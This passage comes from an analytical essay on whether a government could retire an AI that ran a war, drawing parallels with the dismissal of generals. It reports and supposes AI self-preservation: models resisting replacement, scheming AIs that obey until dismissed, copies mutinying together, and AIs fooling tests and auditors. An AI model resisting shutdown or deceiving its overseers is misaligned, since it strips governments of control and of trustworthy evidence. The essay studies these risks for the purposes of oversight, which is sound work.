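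Anthropic could also survive without the Pentagon, because it had other customers. Amodei said that its revenue and valuation had grown since it took its stand. But the designation went further than ending a contract, and Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business as a result, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Amodei had offered to help with the handover, and the government penalised his company anyway. A government that does this gives its next supplier less reason to cooperate, just as a ruler who jails generals after they retire quietly gives their successors less reason to step down. Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

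Claude held no command and officers made the decisions, so no soldier had to choose between obeying Claude and obeying its successor. An AI with command authority would raise problems that this case did not.

There is also no sign that Claude resisted its replacement. The closest thing to disobedience in the court record is from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the appeals court, Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, but he was describing what limits chosen by Anthropic might cause, not an AI resisting replacement.

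## How far the lessons carry to an AI credited with winning a war

In the war with Iran, Claude helped to analyse data and officers made the decisions. Suppose another country goes much further and has an AI plan and direct its operations. The AI works through six large commands, with a copy of the model at each headquarters. Officers pass on its orders and are free to object, though by the last year of the war they seldom do. A private company built and still maintains the model. The country wins, and most of the public credits the AI. The government then orders the AI to give up the role, perhaps because the fighting is over or because some officials suspect that it is misaligned.

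Removing an AI, like removing a general, only means ending its control of forces. The government could then delete the model, store it or use it for something harmless.

Some people doubt that any country would get this far. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article written soon after ChatGPT appeared, argues that AI does well in business because companies have plenty of data, many chances to practise and laws to rely on, while wars are rare, confusing and lawless. It jokes that war "at machine speed" will always be ten years away. AI has improved a lot since then, and officials say American forces have used at least two models in a war, so the hypothetical is less far-fetched than it was. But the article's argument that automation changes the work of human staffs more than it replaces them fits the public accounts of Claude's part in Maven fairly well.

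A government could drift into this position without deciding to. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, discuss how wars outside the great powers might lead people to lose control of an AI. Time pressure may persuade a government to deploy a system before anyone has finished the safety work. A long war wears down ministries and headquarters, so AI takes over intelligence, coordination and decisions that people used to handle. Leaders who expect a decisive advantage from moving first may also commit themselves to systems that are hard to remove later. Kempkey and her co-authors call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not try to quantify it. They also say a government at war might instead become more cautious, because one serious error by an unfamiliar system could be disastrous.

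### Legal authority

An AI has no commission, oath or term of office. If the government bought it as a product, it can normally stop using it. Judge Lin said the Pentagon could stop using Claude, even while ruling for Anthropic.

The company that makes an AI may also comply faster than an army would. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company withdrew both models the same day, although it had released Fable widely only that week and called the order a misunderstanding. Much like MacArthur, Anthropic obeyed first and argued afterwards. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said that this should happen through a fair and transparent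 process set out in law.

Anthropic could do this because it controlled access to the models, but it did not control access on the Pentagon's own networks. In the hypothetical, the government itself would probably have to remove the AI.

A government might also have trouble working out exactly what to revoke. A general is usually appointed by a single document, which the office that signed it can cancel. An AI's authority would more likely build up during the war through emergency orders, contracts and software permissions. Peacetime law may not help much. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, says that no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the American military. Autonomous weapons come under a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time.

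Suppose the legislature approved the AI's role for the duration of hostilities, the defence ministry signed the contract with its maker, and each of the six commanders allowed it to move reserves without asking. If the war then ends in a ceasefire instead of a treaty, lawyers could disagree about which permissions still apply. Officers who wanted to keep the AI would cite one document and the minister another, as Caesar cited the law on his consulship against the Senate's decrees. Kempkey and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which nobody in a conflict zone has both undisputed jurisdiction over an AI and the physical access to inspect it or shut it down.

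Victory would also deprive the government of a useful argument. The war with Iran helped the American government in court against Anthropic, but once a war is won, the government can no longer point to the fighting.

Most of these problems would disappear if the original delegation named an office that could end it and set an expiry date. But someone would have to insist on those terms while the country was losing and its leaders had more urgent concerns.

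### Ready successor

AI companies regularly replace their models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for software developers, says that the company sets a retirement date for a model it is phasing out and recommends a replacement. A government could also have the new model plan the same operations as the old one for a few weeks, without directing any of them, and compare their plans. Lincoln had no way to test Burnside like this before Fredericksburg.

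If officials suspect that the AI is misaligned, the most convenient successor, a newer model from the same company, may be the wrong choice. The company probably trained both models in much the same way, so the newer one could easily have the same fault. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that systems built on the same or similar models can share strategies, biases and limitations. The government might then have to turn to a rival company or to human staffs.

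A rival's model would need time. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, which only supported human decisions.

Human staffs might have lost the ability to do the work. After several years, the captains who should have learned to plan supply operations have learned to check the AI's plans instead, and some of the colonels who knew how to plan such operations have retired. This is the most worrying possibility for a government that wants to be able to do without AI altogether.

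*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives a reason to be more hopeful. Computers created a lot of new work for the people who had to design, maintain and repair their software. The article cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel on the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. He pointed out that the armed forces flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and that people had left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. If an AI-run war were similar, the army would end it with many people who understood the AI's work in detail. But repairing a planning system takes different skills from planning a campaign, so this only partly answers the worry.

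The AI's replacements, like Zhukov's, would have an easier job if the government acted in peacetime. A human staff that was out of practice could probably run an army at peace, but it would be a serious risk if the enemy was likely to attack again.

### Who would defend the AI

The AI's maker would lose an important contract and a good advertisement. But a large AI company has other customers, and it may not want a fight with its own government. It might even want the model gone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The maker knows the model's faults better than anyone, so its support would influence the public whichever side it took.

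Officers are harder to predict, because they compete with the AI for credit. MacArthur's staff shared in his glory, but if people believe a machine won the war, they may conclude that the generals did not. Many senior officers would therefore have a reason to say that the AI was a useful tool and that soldiers did the fighting. This could help the government as much as the Joint Chiefs' testimony helped Truman. Other officers will have built their careers on working with the AI and, like Pétain's veterans from Verdun, would have a stake in its reputation.

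Voters might be very attached to an AI that they thought had saved their country. GPT-4o's users protested for months over a model that had only helped them through personal difficulties. But an AI can't run for president, ride in a parade or address Congress. Pétain could turn his reputation into votes by taking a side in public, but an AI confined to military networks would have no public voice. Polls taken before the AI was removed would probably exaggerate the danger too, as they did before Zelensky dismissed Zaluzhny.

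A government that switched off the AI would probably have more trouble with voters' fear of another attack than with their gratitude for the victory. Britons could thank Churchill and still vote for Attlee because they were thinking about housing. If voters expect another attack, they will ask who is going to stop it, and a leader who has just switched off the AI credited with winning the last war will need a convincing answer.

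The government could try to reduce the credit the AI gets for the victory by checking whether the AI deserved it. This should be easier than with a general. Investigators could look up what the AI recommended on a given day, then give the information it had to a human staff or another model and see whether they choose the same plan. If they usually do, the AI was less exceptional than people thought. Nobody could test Hindenburg's contribution at Tannenberg this way. However, the test can't show how the enemy would have responded to a different plan.

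The records may also be secret or incomplete. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping any data, and Amodei said he did not know what Claude had done in the strike on the Iranian school. Voters would have to rely largely on officials who wanted the AI removed and who might have spent the war praising it. A government that had won support for its war by praising its AI's brilliance would face a difficulty like the one Bush's White House had with Petraeus.

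### Safe exit

The nearest existing parallel to a general's pension is a set of promises that Anthropic made about its own models in November 2025. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up a model, so keeping them means Anthropic could run the model again.

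Anthropic also interviews each model when retiring it and records any preferences the model expresses about future models, but does not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It did ask for a standard interview process and more support for users who had become attached to particular models, and Anthropic developed both.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on better terms on 5 January 2026. Paying users can still talk to the model, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter because it had expressed an interest in sharing its "musings and reflections". Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them. The company has not promised to do the same for other models.

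Storing a model costs far less than honouring a general, and it may be safer. Hindenburg came out of retirement in 1925 to become president, but a stored model can't do anything until someone runs it. Storage is also reversible, so a government that feared another war would not have to destroy its best planner.

It is much less clear whether the AI would value any of this. Anthropic is unsure about the moral status of its models, and it warns that a model's answers in an interview can depend on the context and on how far the model trusts the company. A misaligned AI might also have aims unrelated to its own survival. If it were trying to bring about a particular state of the world, storage would be worth no more to it than deletion. In the acceptance inequality, retirement would then be as bad as punishment, and the AI would comply only if it had no chance of resisting successfully. On Morstein-Marx's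 reading, Caesar was a little like this, since immunity alone would not have satisfied him.

The promise might not be believable either. Anthropic's commitments do not bind any government, and they would end if the company closed. The soldiers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model could threaten a coup before the government disbanded them, but a stored AI model has no way to object if someone deletes it. A developer still has some reason to keep its word, because later AI models may learn from their training data how it treated earlier ones.

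An AI also raises a conflict that most generals do not. The most generous thing Anthropic did for Opus 3 was to let people keep using it, and a government could hardly offer that to an AI it suspected of being misaligned.

The terms of an AI's exit may not matter much. McClellan and MacArthur seem to have accepted removal mainly out of duty, and developers can try to train an AI to accept replacement whatever it gets in return. The government would then need to know whether the training had worked.

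### Obedience of the force

A government can switch off an AI but not a general, though a stop order may fail if it depends on the systems it is meant to stop. Human soldiers also have less reason to follow an AI into a mutiny. They may admire it, but they do not expect it to give them land, as Caesar's men expected of him, or to share their punishment if the mutiny fails.

The copies of the model at the six headquarters are a different matter. Suppose first that six human generals command the six corps, that a mutiny needs at least four of them, and that each would join with a probability of 0.1, regardless of what the others do. The chance of a mutiny is

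15 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.0013,

or about one in 800. Now replace the generals with six copies of one model. There is again a 10% chance that any particular copy would resist, but the copies share whatever disposition they have, so either all of them resist or none does. The chance of a mutiny is 0.1, nearly eighty times higher.

The copies would cause minor trouble less often. The chance that at least one of six independent generals resists is about 47%, compared with 10% for the copies. But a single disobedient general gives the government a warning and leaves it with five others to deal with him. A government that relied on copies would see long periods of perfect discipline and might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

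This comparison is unfair to the AI in one respect, because generals do not decide independently. They went to the same academies, they talk to each other, and in a crisis each watches what the others do. Suppose that one dismissal in five insults the whole army. After such a dismissal, each corps has a 50% chance of joining a mutiny, and after any other dismissal, none joins. Each corps still has a 10% chance of joining overall, but the chance of a mutiny rises to about 7%. On these assumptions, the copies are only about one and a half times as dangerous as the generals.

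The copies might also be less alike than the example assumes. Each would have different instructions and see different information, and they might have to coordinate as people do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an unauthorised action that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined, which suggests such agents act neither as one nor independently. Different instructions would probably help less if the tendency to resist came from the training that all the copies share.

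The government could also buy its models from several makers. The table shows the effect if models from the same maker always acted together and models from different makers were completely independent.

| Who runs the six commands | Chance that at least four resist |
|---|---|
| Six independent generals | 0.13% |
| Six generals who may share a grievance | 6.9% |
| Copies of one model | 10% |
| Models from two makers, three commands each | 1% |
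| Models from three makers, two commands each | 2.8% |

Using three makers is worse than using two. Any two of the three would control four commands, enough for a mutiny, whereas with two makers both would have to resist. The number of makers therefore matters less than how many of them would have to join a mutiny for it to succeed.

It is also optimistic to assume that models from different makers would resist independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors always moved together. If resistance had a correlation of 0.78, the middle of that range, the chance of a mutiny with two makers would rise from 1% to about 8%, and adding the second maker would help very little.

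That is probably too pessimistic. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, since two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. According to the study, the models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

However, other research also suggests that models from different companies can behave alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

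*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write the same program independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI models, they also found substantial overlap in the failures.

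All these studies measured mistakes, such as misjudged forecasts, rather than defiance of a government. They show that using systems from different makers doesn't guarantee independence, but not how correlated the systems' disobedience would be.

Disobedient officers are also sometimes valuable. Forethought points out that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, and thinks they probably prevented something worse. If AI ran all the commands and obeyed whoever held office, no commander would refuse a president who wanted to stay in power illegally. So the government in the hypothetical should want an AI that accepts a lawful dismissal, which is harder to specify than one that accepts any order. Forethought mentions proposals to train government AI to follow the law rather than just follow instructions, but notes that people still have to decide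 which laws it should follow and how it should judge whether an action would break them.

### What a record of obedience is worth

The AI's defenders would point out that it had carried out every order throughout the war. That record is good evidence that it is competent and fairly good evidence that it wanted to win, but much weaker evidence about what it would do when dismissed.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call AI systems "scheming" if they covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals. Such a system would have strong reason to obey during the war, because obedience would keep it in its position and bring it more authority. An order to step down might be the first to conflict with its aims.

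Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the AI would resist dismissal. If such an AI would also disobey about one wartime order in a hundred, while a loyal one would never disobey, then 300 orders carried out without a lapse lower the estimate to about 0.5%. But if the disloyal AI would obey every order as long as the war served its purposes, its record would be the same as a loyal AI's, and the estimate would stay at 10% no matter how many orders the AI carried out.

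The same is true of generals up to a point. Caesar served in Gaul for nine years before he marched on Italy. But governments have dismissed many generals, and most complied, so a ruler has some idea of how people behave when they lose a command. Generals have families, pensions and reputations to think about. No one has comparable experience with AI, because none of the models companies have retired so far commanded an army.

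An optimist could reply that a government can test an AI in ways it could not test a person, so it doesn't have to rely on the record. Truman could not have staged a hundred false dismissals to see how MacArthur would react, but AI developers do run such tests, and they sometimes find problems. Anthropic reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions in fictional scenarios where they faced replacement by a newer version and had no other recourse. Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but behaved worse when the scenario left it no ethical option. The copies' similarity helps here, because what investigators learn about one copy probably applies to all six.

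Forethought argues that AIs are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and automatically leave records that other AI systems can check. In 1957, Khrushchev had no such way to find out what Zhukov wanted.

Each of these advantages has a weakness that matters most with a scheming AI. An AI that can tell a test from a real dismissal may behave well only in the test, and then a hundred successful tests are little better evidence than one. Its written reasoning may leave out whatever it is trying to hide. If the government uses other AI systems as auditors, they may share the AI's blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a finding that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them, and that errors become more alike across many pairs of models as the models become more capable.

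Even a model's apparent acceptance of retirement can be hard to interpret. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models express a strong aversion to retirement and that newer ones express much less. Anthropic has said it wants to train models to regard retirement more positively, and it may have succeeded. Starlight suspects that the newer models have instead adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in a way that harms them. A government would mainly want to know whether a model that says it is content to be retired would actually comply, and neither interpretation answers that question.

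Some of the best evidence might come from real orders during the war. The government could tell the AI to hand one of its six commands to a human staff for a month, then do the same with each of the others in turn. The staffs would stay in practice, and officials would see how the AI behaved when it lost control of real forces. They would still not know how it would react to losing all six permanently, just as a general who returns from leave has not shown that he would accept dismissal.
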